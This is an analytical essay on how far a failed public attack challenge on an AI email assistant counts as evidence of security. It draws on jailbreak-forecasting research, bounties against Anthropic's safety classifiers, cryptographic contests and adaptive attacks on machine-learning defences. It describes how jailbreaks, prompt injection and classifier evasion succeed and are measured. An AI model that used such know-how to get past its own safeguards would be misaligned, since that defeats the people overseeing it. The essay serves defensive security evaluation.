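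Even if three of the 2,000 had broken Fiu, the organiser could have estimated only the share of people above the threshold, not how fast the tail falls beyond it. Estimating the fall would require several targets of different difficulty or a continuous measure of how close each attempt came. Irarrázaval thought that some emails had come closer than others. Because a language model chooses its words partly at random, closeness can be measured as an email's chance of succeeding each time it is sent. One failed email might succeed once in 10,000 repetitions, and another once in a billion.

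### Forecasting from near-successes

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this randomness to forecast how well the best of many thousands of inputs will work, starting from a few hundred. They first measure each input's elicitation probability, the chance that this one fixed input produces the unwanted behaviour when someone samples the model's answer. Then they convert each probability p into a score:

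ψ = −log(−log p),

with natural logarithms. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, a probability of 50% has a score of 0.37, and 99% has a score of 4.6. The conversion keeps the inputs in the same order but stretches the scale, so that scores can rise without limit while probabilities stay below 1. Any forecast of a score therefore converts back into a valid probability.

Next they sort the scores and look at the ten highest. Let S(ψ) be the share of inputs with a score above ψ. If the tail of the scores is exponential, the logarithm of S falls along a straight line:

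log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative and b is now the line's intercept. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten points by least squares. To forecast the best of n inputs, they look for the score Q that one input in n exceeds, so that S(Q) = 1/n. This gives −log n = aQ + b, and therefore

Q = −(log n + b)/a.

Converting the score back into a probability gives p = e^(−e^(−Q)), or equivalently

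−log p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a).

Since a is negative, −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of inputs grows tenfold. Suppose the factor is one half, and that the best of the first 100 inputs works one time in a million. Halving −log p is the same as taking the square root of p, so the best of the first 1,000 inputs would work one time in a thousand, and the best of the first 10,000 about one time in 32.

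| Number of inputs | −log p for the best | Chance that the best input works |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 1.7 | 18% |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the first 100 inputs would have had at most one chance in 10,000 of seeing a success. By measuring the same 100 inputs more carefully, the tester could have forecast that the strongest of 100,000 inputs would work about one time in six. That forecast is sensitive to the slope, however. If −log p fell to 60% of its value with each tenfold increase in the number of inputs, instead of 50%, the forecast would be 5%. If it fell to 40%, the forecast would be 41%.

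The straight line assumes a particular shape for the tail, which is equivalent to fixing ξ at zero for the scores. Jones and colleagues give two reasons for it. The first is that maxima from many distributions converge to the Gumbel family. This does not guarantee a straight line, because a normal tail also belongs to that family but its logarithm bends downwards. A straight line through such a tail would forecast too high a score, and the error would grow the further the line was extended. The second reason is an analogy between choosing the best of n inputs and training a language model, in which the logarithm of the loss falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the effort. Still, ten points could not have determined ξ with any precision, so fixing it was probably sensible.

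### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers divided these into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, used the evaluation sets to forecast results on the deployment sets, and compared the forecasts with what they measured. For most of this work they computed the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, or a key word in it, instead of sampling complete answers, which takes much more computation.

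The baseline was a log-normal model, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| What they forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the deployment set | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of inputs above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
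| Chance of at least one harmful answer, with one answer per input | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The baseline did worse because it used ordinary inputs to predict extraordinary ones. It also underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Underestimates are more dangerous because they give a developer false confidence when deciding whether to release a model, while an overestimate leads at worst to an unnecessary delay.

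An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Forecasts from 1,000 inputs had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.0 for forecasts from 100. The method is useful for spotting an approaching problem, but a single forecast is too unreliable to treat as the risk of one deployment.

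A smaller experiment was closer to what a defender needs. The researchers sent 10,000 requests to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, sampled at least 100 complete answers to each, and counted the answers that contained a key word. The average error was 0.17, compared with 0.47 from assuming that the highest probability in the evaluation set would stay the highest. The errors were probably smaller partly because so few samples can measure only fairly large probabilities. When no input in the evaluation set worked more than half the time but one in the deployment set did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

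The third row of the table describes the combined risk from many inputs that are each unlikely to work. If each of a million inputs works one time in a million, someone who sends them all has a 63% chance of at least one success. Jones and colleagues found that this combined risk could be high even when every individual probability was low. For a secret that can leak only once, the combined risk matters more than the success rate of the best input.

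HackMyClaw's organiser could have tried a version of this by sending each of his thousands of failed emails repeatedly to fresh copies of Fiu and counting how often the file leaked. This would have been expensive, because if the best email worked one time in a million, he would have needed about a million repetitions of it to see one leak.

### Measuring very small probabilities

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced the work this takes. They first showed how much a single answer can miss by giving five openly available models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, and comparing each model's most predictable answer with 10,000 random samples.

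| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes matter a great deal because a single answer judged harmful is enough for a request to count. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then with 10,000 samples per request it would flag 63% of requests whose answers were all harmless. The low figure for Olmo suggests that this judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but some of the increase may still come from the judge's errors.

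To measure such probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activations so that it refuses less often, and sample answers from that version. Then they correct for having used the wrong model. If p(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, and q(x) the probability that the unsafe version does, each harmful answer counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The estimate from k samples is

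(1/k) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the harmful answers.

Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully one time in 10,000 and the unsafe version does so half the time. Among 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 250 will be harmful, with an average weight of 1/5,000. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. By comparison, 500 samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of including no harmful answers. In their experiments, importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

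The correction works well only if the unsafe version gives the same kinds of harmful answers as the original. If the original rarely fails in some way, and the unsafe version almost never fails that way, the estimate will usually be too low, and occasionally a single answer with an enormous weight will make it far too high. To limit this, Angell and colleagues mix the two models or switch back to the original after the first few words. The method also needs access to the model's weights, so Anthropic could apply it to Fiu's model but Irarrázaval could not. No one has yet tried it on agents or long conversations, where an assistant such as Fiu would need it.

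The researchers had another model rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. These small differences in wording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. In a check on 100 requests with 100 samples each, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 5% of the original requests and to 31% of the most harmful rewrites. A failed email to Fiu is therefore poor evidence against the idea behind it, which might have had a much better chance in other words.

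Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst of a set of unseen requests. They measured 30% of the 7,725 rewrites and used the results to predict whether any of a given number of requests from the other 70% would exceed a chosen probability τ. Their formula is the one for the best of N attackers, turned round:

P(at least one above τ) = 1 − F(τ)^n.

The forecasts agreed well with the measurements, but this test was easier than the one Jones and colleagues used. F came directly from the measured requests, without an extreme value curve, so the forecast for any probability above the highest one measured is zero. The split was also random, so nearly every request in the second group was closely related to some in the first. The measurement method is the more valuable contribution, because it could supply Jones and colleagues' line with probabilities of real harmful answers instead of the probability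 of one chosen sentence.

### When the next attacker is not another draw

All these forecasts assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the measured ones. Jones and colleagues state that they study changes in the number of inputs, not in their kind. In a public challenge, the assumption can fail even within the measured data. Fiu became more suspicious during the contest, so the same email might have had quite different chances of success if sent a week later. Repeating every email on a fresh copy of Fiu would fix that, but the highest scores could still all come from one person. If the top ten were all variations on one participant's template, the fitted line would describe how that template's scores vary and give little idea of how well a new template could score.

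The inputs must also be independent of the model's earlier answers. In the experiments on dangerous substances, a program wrote all the requests in advance. An attacker who reads each answer and improves the next attempt might reach a success probability in 50 attempts that independent inputs would reach only after millions. The formula's n then no longer measures what the attacker has done. Models of repeated attempts, including those that use a Beta distribution for the success probabilities, need a similar assumption.

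A new kind of attacker causes the most serious failure. Suppose N attackers come from the old population, with distribution F, and M come from a new one, with distribution G. The chance that they all fail against a defence of difficulty b is

F(b)^N × G(b)^M.

Measurements of the old population give information only about F, however many there are. Suppose the old attackers' skill is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the difficulty is 5.5. The chance that a million of them all fail is about 98%, and a perfect extreme value analysis would give exactly that figure. But one new attacker from a population with the same spread and a mean of 6 would have a 69% chance of success. Extrapolating from the old population cannot reveal this.

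Existing attackers can move from one population to the other. Someone who builds a private copy of the assistant, as veganmosfet did, becomes a different kind of attacker from someone who sends three emails and gets no answer, even if the two are equally talented. The spread of AI tools that help novices attack has a similar effect on many people at once. A defender who expects such attackers has to recruit some of them, give them the same tools, and measure their near-successes separately. Twenty of them among 2,000 casual participants would be too few to estimate the shape of their own tail, but could show whether their typical skill already exceeds the best likely to be found among the casual participants.

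## Allowing for attackers who stayed away

An organiser can measure only the attackers who choose to enter a challenge. Most reasons for staying away apply more strongly to skilled attackers than to casual ones, so entrants probably include a smaller share of experts than the population a defender is worried about.

### What an expert gives up by entering

Suppose an expert values an hour at $100 and expects to need ten hours to break Fiu, so the attempt costs $1,000 in time. HackMyClaw's launch prize of $100 would pay for one of those hours. The later prize of $1,000 would just cover the cost, but only for an expert certain to succeed and to be first, because HackMyClaw's page promised the whole prize to the first person to send in the secret.

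An attack is profitable on average only if the chance of winning times the prize exceeds the cost. An expert who sees a 20% chance of success in the ten hours needs a prize of at least $5,000. If five such experts compete for one prize, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, so each has about a 13% chance of winning and the prize has to be about $7,400. Willison reports that the model's usage cost $500, so a prize large enough to make the attempt worthwhile for five experts would have cost about fifteen times as much as running the assistant.

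The required prize also rises as the target gets harder. At a 2% chance of success, even an expert without competitors would need a prize of $50,000. A fixed prize therefore attracts fewer experts to a system that looks strong, so a null result is weakest as evidence where people are most inclined to believe it. Some experts will enter anyway, out of curiosity or for the reputation, but the calculation doesn't estimate how many.

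An expert who already has a working attack may lose money as well as time by entering a contest. In *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), a reply on the Cypherpunks mailing list, one writer argued that some people who could win a contest will not report their success because they can earn far more by waiting until the product ships and then using what they know. The flaw in Schechter and Smith's model was worth $40,000 to the thief, so he would be foolish to hand it in for $1,000.

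Honest researchers face a milder version of this problem. HackMyClaw's terms allowed Irarrázaval to publish the body of any email that Fiu received. Someone who tried a new injection technique therefore risked giving it away, even if the attempt failed. They might otherwise have published it under their own name or sold it to a developer.

The rules also turned away people who specialize in other kinds of attack, because they allowed only email and forbade attacking the server that Fiu ran on. That was sensible for a weekend project, but it gave someone who breaks into servers for a living no reason to take part. A thief who wanted the file could have ignored the rule and tried the server first.

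### Reweighting the entrants

A challenge produces participation-weighted evidence, in which each kind of attacker counts in proportion to how much it took part. A defender would rather weight each kind by its share of the attackers the system will face. If wₖ is the share of class k in that population and sₖ is its success rate, the success rate in the population is

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

Pollsters use the same calculation when too few young people answer a survey. They give each young person's answer more weight, so that young people as a group have their proper share of the result. This works as long as some young people answered.

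Suppose a challenge ends with the following results, and the defender has some idea of who will attack later.

| Kind of attacker | Entrants | Successes | Success rate | Share of expected attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% | 60% |
| Skilled hobbyist | 50 | 5 | 10% | 30% |
| Professional | 0 | None possible | Unknown | 10% |

The raw success rate is 7 out of 1,050, or 0.7%. Reweighting the two classes that took part gives 0.6 × 0.2% + 0.3 × 10%, or 3.1%. The professionals add a tenth of their success rate, which could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the total lies between 3.1% and 13.1%. Another 10,000 casual entrants would barely narrow that range.

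After a null result, every class that took part has an observed rate of zero, and the weights affect only the upper bound. Suppose HackMyClaw's 2,000 participants included just two experts. If each expert succeeds with probability s, both fail with probability (1 − s)². Setting this equal to 0.05, as in the usual bound for zero successes, gives

s = 1 − √0.05 ≈ 78%.

If experts make up 10% of the attackers the defender expects, the overall success rate could be 7.8% even if casual attackers never succeed. Treating all 2,000 people as alike gave a bound of 0.15%, about fifty times lower. If five experts had tried and all failed, the bound on the expert success rate would be 45%, and with ten it would be 26%.

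Reweighting also assumes that the experts who entered are as good as the experts who didn't. If ten of twenty experts already know a technique that works and stay away to protect it, and the other ten enter and fail, the bound is 26% even though half of the twenty could have succeeded. An organiser can't correct for this by asking entrants about their experience, because all twenty would give the same answer.

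HackMyClaw required no registration, so Irarrázaval had no record of which participants were experts. Without one, he could not have reweighted the result even if he had known exactly which attackers to worry about.

### Schneier's argument against cracking contests

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier made the best-known case against treating failed attacks as evidence of security. In the 1990s, companies often offered large prizes to anyone who could break their products, then advertised that nobody had. *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (Schneier, 1998) argued that a product that has survived a contest is not obviously more trustworthy than one that never had one.

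Schneier argues partly that the contests' rules are unfair. Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows the algorithm (Kerckhoffs's principle), and they count as a break any result that shows a cipher is weaker than advertised. Contest organisers tend to hand over an encrypted file and pay only for the original text. Most don't disclose the algorithm, and most academic cryptographers won't spend months reconstructing it. Schneier lists several widely used ciphers, including the one on DVDs, that researchers broke within months of their designs becoming public, although some had been in use for years.

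His best example is FEAL, a cipher from the 1980s. Its designers published an encrypted file and offered a prize to the first person who recovered the text. Nobody ever won, even though FEAL was badly flawed and cryptographers went on to break it repeatedly, using several different methods.

Schneier also objects that nobody controls the analysis. If ten people each work for 100 hours, they may have done 1,000 hours of distinct work, or they may all have tried the same things. They may not even be competent. Duplicated effort is the same problem as correlated attempts in a challenge log, but here nobody measured the hours.

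The prize money may also be too small to attract skilled attackers. At $125 an hour, which Schneier considered a conservative rate for a competent cryptanalyst, a $10,000 prize pays for two weeks of work, and he thought that was too little even to get through the code. He thought $100,000 might be worth a look and $1 million would start to be interesting. At that hourly rate, HackMyClaw's final prize paid for one working day. Entrants may also lose to a faster competitor or find that the company refuses to pay, so skilled people prefer work they are hired to do or can publish.

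He ends with a comparison. If he offered $10,000 to the first person to break into his house and steal a book, and nobody did, his house might still be insecure. Perhaps no burglar heard about the offer, or perhaps one broke in, looked around, and decided to come back when there was something better to take.

The argument shows convincingly that some null results are worthless, but not that all of them are. Surviving a contest is evidence of soundness to the extent that sound systems would survive it more often than flawed ones. FEAL's contest was so hard to win that a terrible cipher survived it, so observers could learn almost nothing from its survival. Surviving a contest that flawed systems usually lose would be much better evidence, and Schneier allows for this. He praises the challenges run by the company RSA and describes his own contest for the cipher Twofish, which offered $10,000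 for the best criticism of any kind and published the whole design.

### The SDMI challenge

Less than two years later, the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music companies, provided a good test of Schneier's argument. It had six candidate technologies for controlling copies of digital music, including four watermarks, which are inaudible changes to a recording that a player could detect. From 15 September to 8 October 2000, SDMI invited the public to defeat the six technologies, with a prize of $10,000 for each.

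Some capable people refused to enter SDMI's contest. BetaNews' *SDMI Denies Hackers Trumped Security* (2000) reported that many in the open-source software community, including the technical editor of *Linux Journal*, had called for a boycott. David Wagner, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, read the rules and decided not to take part. He told eWeek, in *Sound Hack?* (2001), that no researcher would sign the non-disclosure agreement that SDMI required from winners. His university work was publicly funded, and he published his results. SDMI still received 447 submissions, so nobody could tell from the number of entries that anyone had stayed away.

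A team from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox, which included the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, took part without accepting all the terms. The team gave up any claim to the prize to keep the right to publish. Craver, McGregor and colleagues report in *Reading Between the Lines* that, for each watermark, SDMI supplied one song with and without the mark and a second song with the mark only. Entrants had to remove the mark from the second song without spoiling the sound. They could send their attempts to an automatic checker, but according to Felten it took six to eight hours to return a result, whereas a music pirate could test attempts immediately on their own player.

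The checker confirmed that the team had defeated all four watermarks. The other two technologies were barely testable. The checker for one of them rejected even the correct examples that SDMI had supplied, and SDMI never repaired it. SDMI gave entrants no music for the other. If nobody broke those two, it was most likely because nobody could try properly.

SDMI officially found that entrants had hacked only one of six technologies. Attempts on the other watermarks had also satisfied the checker, but SDMI then applied further tests, which Linux Today's summary of a Salon report describes. One attack failed because listeners judged, by two votes to one, that it had damaged the sound. Another failed because it did not work on all three songs tested. Entrants had to accept secrecy to reach this stage and compete for the money, as Linux Today's summary of a Register article explains, so the Princeton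 team had stopped before it.

SDMI had a reasonable point about sound quality, since an attack that ruins a song is little use to a pirate. Craver and colleagues acknowledge that the question remained open, though they were confident they could refine their attacks with more marked music to study. But someone who read only the official result would have believed that five of the six technologies had withstood attack. That figure excluded the team with the most thorough published analysis because of a contract, not because of any failure by the team.

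The legal risk continued after the contest. Felten feared prosecution under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law against circumventing copy protection, and Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks* reported on the consortium's efforts to suppress the results. On 26 April 2001, Felten (2001) told a conference in Pittsburgh that his team would not present its paper that day, although the reviewers had recommended it enthusiastically. The paper came out later that year. Anyone considering the next challenge would have had this example in mind.

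### Contests that nobody won

SDMI's prizes were small. The messaging company Telegram offered much more for breaking the encryption of its secret chats, and still had no winner. Its first contest, in the winter of 2013–14, offered $200,000 to anyone who could decipher intercepted messages. Telegram's *Security Contest Winter 2013-2014 FAQ* allowed entrants to watch the traffic and send altered packets to the server, but not to control the server itself.

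In December 2013, soon after the contest opened, a user of the Russian website Habrahabr noticed that a malicious server could place itself undetected between two people setting up a secret chat. This did not meet the contest's restricted goal, but Telegram paid $100,000 for it anyway and changed the protocol. The contest therefore ended without a winner even though an outsider had found a serious flaw while it was running.

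Telegram announced a second, fairer contest later in 2014, with a prize of $300,000. Entrants acted as someone controlling Telegram's servers and had to extract a secret email address and password from a conversation between two simulated users. Telegram's *Crypto Contest Ends* reported that nobody had succeeded by the beginning of February 2015.

Cryptographers later published weaknesses in Telegram's encryption. In 2015, Jakob Jakobsen and Claudio Orlandi showed that an attacker could change an encrypted message into a different one that decrypts to the same text, which modern definitions of secure encryption rule out. They knew of no way to use this to read messages. In 2021, Martin Albrecht and colleagues described four more attacks, on a later version of the protocol used in ordinary chats. One let an attacker on the network change the order of messages, and the others were mostly impractical.

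None of these later findings would have won the $300,000, so they do not contradict the null result. They fit Schneier's complaint that contests pay for one kind of break and ignore the rest. The second contest is moderate evidence that in early 2015 nobody who wanted $300,000 knew a practical way to read a secret chat. It is not evidence that the design was sound, though many people took it that way.

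The RSA challenges that Schneier praised produced a null result with a better record. RSA encryption is secure only if nobody can find the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a very large number. RSA's research laboratory published a list of such products, of increasing length, and offered prizes for factoring them. The longest, RSA-2048, has 617 digits and carried a $200,000 prize, which nobody had claimed when the company ended the challenge in 2007. In 2020, when researchers factored a 250-digit number from the list, RSA-2048 was still far out of reach.

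The design of this challenge answers most of Schneier's objections. The problem was completely public. Mathematicians were already working on it, so the organisers did not need the prize to attract them. The shorter numbers were factored one after another, roughly in order of length, which showed that capable people were trying and how far they had got. But the lack of a public solution for the longer numbers is evidence only about people who would have announced one. An intelligence agency with a much faster method would have gained more by keeping it secret than by collecting $200,000.

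### Anthropic's invited bounty and public demonstration

Anthropic has run the most informative series of challenges on an AI system. The challenges tested Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that check a language model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. The classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to almost any forbidden question in a field such as chemical weapons. A method that keeps working is more concerning than one leaked answer because making a weapon takes many steps.

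*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports the first test, a two-month bounty for invited participants. About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405. Most had jailbreaking experience, and some hunted for bugs full time. The researchers counted 183 participants as active, meaning each sent at least 15 queries and was blocked by the classifiers at least three times.

Participants had to use one method to get answers to ten forbidden questions. The top payment was $15,000, with smaller payments for fewer answers. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model gave. One seemed to, but it relied on a bug that let a little text through after the classifier triggered.

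This was a much better test than HackMyClaw. Participants knew the system's architecture, saw its responses, and could resubmit a report after learning which answers had passed. Sharma and colleagues also estimated the effort at about 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, using usage logs calibrated against the hours 69 participants reported. Schneier's question about what the hours contained remains unanswered.

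The selection was still far from random. Another Anthropic model graded applicants on effort, skill and ethics, and the company admitted the highest scorers. Anthropic had little choice because the subject was weapons, but this screening excluded the people most like the attackers it was worried about. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were only a subset of potential adversaries.

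The pay was also lower than the headline figure suggests. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour. An expert who valued an hour at $100 would have lost money at that average rate. One who was confident of finding a universal jailbreak could have spent 150 hours on it and broken even. The top prize was therefore large enough for experts who expected to win, but not for those who only wanted to take a serious look.

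The prototype was also weak as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A system that refuses so much is easier to defend, like the obstinate email bot a commenter imagined in the HackMyClaw thread.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic ran a public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. It probably used the later classifiers, which added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's own account, reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and roughly 3,700 hours. On the third day, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

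Nobody passed every level in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak and that another had a borderline one. It paid the four a total of $55,000. They succeeded after the prizes were offered, but also after people had several days to learn the system, and it's impossible to tell from the dates which mattered more.

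The two results can be explained without assuming that the open crowd was better than the invited experts or that the new classifiers were weaker. The bounty's null result was unsurprising even for a system that one team in a public crowd could break within a week. If each of the bounty's 183 active participants had had the same 1-in-339 chance as someone in the demonstration, there would have been a 58% chance that all of them failed. If we count hours instead and assume one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, the chance of finding none in 4,720 hours would have been 28%.

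An automatic grader also made the demonstration easier than a real attack by telling participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked.

### What later bounties found

Anthropic kept paying people to attack newer versions, with top payments of $25,000 to $35,000. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report the results for four systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They call a method a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, and universal if it gets the model to answer all eight.

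| System | Queries in the bounty | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate checks on questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the question | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two classifiers, a cheap one that refers doubtful cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version, which also reads the protected model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

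The finders of the four universal jailbreaks of the earlier design reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The only universal jailbreak of the single classifier took 100 hours. An expert who charges $100 an hour could justify spending that long for a $25,000 prize if success were reasonably likely.

The two-classifier system best illustrates the problem of absent attackers. Its bounty was larger than the single classifier's but produced no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert attackers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the system, with substantial effort and automated tools. An outsider who had seen only the bounty results would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the system's robustness, even though the programme was well run, paid well and drew more than half a million queries.

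Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust of the four. It did have the lowest discovery rate, at about 5 high-risk vulnerabilities per million queries, compared with 19 for the earlier design. But if the final version had been exactly as weak as the earlier design, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with one or none about 12% of the time and no universal jailbreaks 32% of the time. These figures treat queries as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The final version is probably better, since its design removes known weaknesses, but the bounty alone does not establish that.

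### What the silence of a paid programme is worth

These programmes are also the best reply to Schneier, who argued that contests offer too little money and attract the wrong people, and that they go unwon because nobody serious tries. Serious people did try in Anthropic's bounties, and they found flaws in every version that Cunningham and colleagues tested. When participants in a programme regularly find flaws, their failure to find one is also evidence.

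The four bounties allow a rough estimate of how much a bounty that finds no universal jailbreak should lower the odds that one exists. Three of the systems certainly had universal jailbreaks, because somebody eventually found one in each, and the bounties found them in two of the three. If a bounty misses a universal jailbreak one time in three, and never reports one that doesn't exist, then a bounty that finds none should divide the odds by three. Someone who had been 90% sure that the final version had a universal jailbreak should then be 75% sure.

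The true reduction is probably smaller, because three cases are too few for a reliable miss rate and the final version received fewer queries than any of the others. The reduction also applies mainly to jailbreaks that people like the bounty's participants could find. It is still real, though, and an organiser could improve on it by paying for more hours or by inviting the outside experts who broke the two-classifier system to try again.

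Schneier would probably not object to much of this. He thought the measure of trustworthiness was how much analysis people had done, and a good bounty is one way to buy analysis. His argument applies much more strongly to HackMyClaw, whose participants had never shown that they could break an assistant of that kind. Suppose that together they had a 10% chance of breaking a vulnerable one. Someone who was 90% sure that Fiu was vulnerable should still be 89% sure after all 6,000 emails failed.

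## Testing against attackers who adapt to the defence

A null result is better evidence when the attackers have studied the defence and adapted their methods to it. Researchers have tested machine-learning defences this way since at least 2017, usually after the developers had reported good results from their own tests, and most of the defences proved weaker than reported.

### Three rounds of broken image defences

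The early tests concerned programs that label pictures. An attacker can make such a program mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods of detecting these pictures and got past all ten.

The developers had mostly tested their detectors on weak attacks that ignored the detector. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than expected when Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack that still ignored the detector. Against an attacker who knew exactly how the detector worked, five of the methods added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only with simple pictures. One detector caught 98.5% of the attacks that ignored it, but none of those designed to fool both it and the classifier.

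The most successful method added randomness to the program and treated a picture as suspicious if repeated runs disagreed about it. Carlini and Wagner designed an attack for this method, but the detector still caught 60% of the pictures. They realised that the attack used a poor measure of its progress. After they replaced the measure, the attack succeeded 98% of the time, although they had to alter the pictures more. Anyone who had stopped after the first adaptive attack would have reported that the defence was fairly strong.

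Most attacks on image programs follow the gradient, a calculation of how the program's error would change if each pixel changed slightly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year and that were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access. Seven of them made the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness or a step with abrupt jumps, which stopped the standard attacks without removing the weakness. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly, by averaging over the randomness or replacing the abrupt step with a smooth approximation.

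They also list signs that an attack is faulty. An attack that can change a picture without limit should always succeed, so one that fails is faulty. An attack with full access should also do at least as well as one without it.

By 2020, developers tested almost all new defences against adaptive attacks, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) nevertheless broke all thirteen defences they had picked from recent conferences. Some developers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence. Others had designed the attack to maximise a quantity that was a bad proxy for success, so even a perfect search could have failed. The attacks that worked were simpler than those in the original papers and needed no new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive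 attacks, because each defence needs its own.

Across the three studies, researchers broke 30 of 32 defences at least partly. This is a good reason to be sceptical of a developer's own tests, but it is not the failure rate of all defences, because the researchers didn't choose the defences at random and the 2018 study left out two that came with mathematical proofs. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) names two approaches that have withstood adaptive attacks, but both have serious drawbacks. The paper reports that training a program on adversarial examples remains effective but scales poorly and makes the program less accurate on ordinary pictures. Defences with proofs typically guarantee protection only against alterations smaller than the eye can detect.

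### Skilled people against simple programs

Attacks on language models are harder to automate than attacks on image models. A program can change a pixel slightly and measure the effect, but there is no equally small change to a word. Success is also harder to recognise when the output is free text. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that automated attacks beat people at fooling image models, while people still did better against language models.

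Their evidence for this comes from *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). The AI data company Scale gave experienced attackers a chat window and 240 harmful requests that models should refuse. Up to three people tried each request in turn, each for at most 30 minutes and without knowing what the others had done. Human reviewers and a language model then checked the successes. The study tested four defences for one small open model. Against three of them, the researchers also ran six automated attacks and counted a request as broken if any of the six succeeded.

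| Defence | Broken by at least one automated attack | Broken by people |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0%, according to its developers | 70.4% |

The automated attacks had to succeed with a single message, whereas people could hold a conversation, and about 92% of their successes took more than one turn. This difference in rules explains part of the gap. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the figures one-to-one, and add that human attackers cost far more than automated ones. The CYGNET row is the least reliable because its 0% comes from earlier tests that may have used a different set-up.

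Even so, the automated results poorly predicted how the defences would do against people. CYGNET looked safer than RR under automated attack, but people broke it more often than they broke RR. The study also supports Irarrázaval's worry about a patient attacker who converses with an assistant, something HackMyClaw's participants could not do.

### Twelve defences that looked strong

The largest test of this kind on language models is reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), which the USENIX Security conference included in its 2026 programme. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tried to break 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers on most of these defences had reported success rates near zero for attackers.

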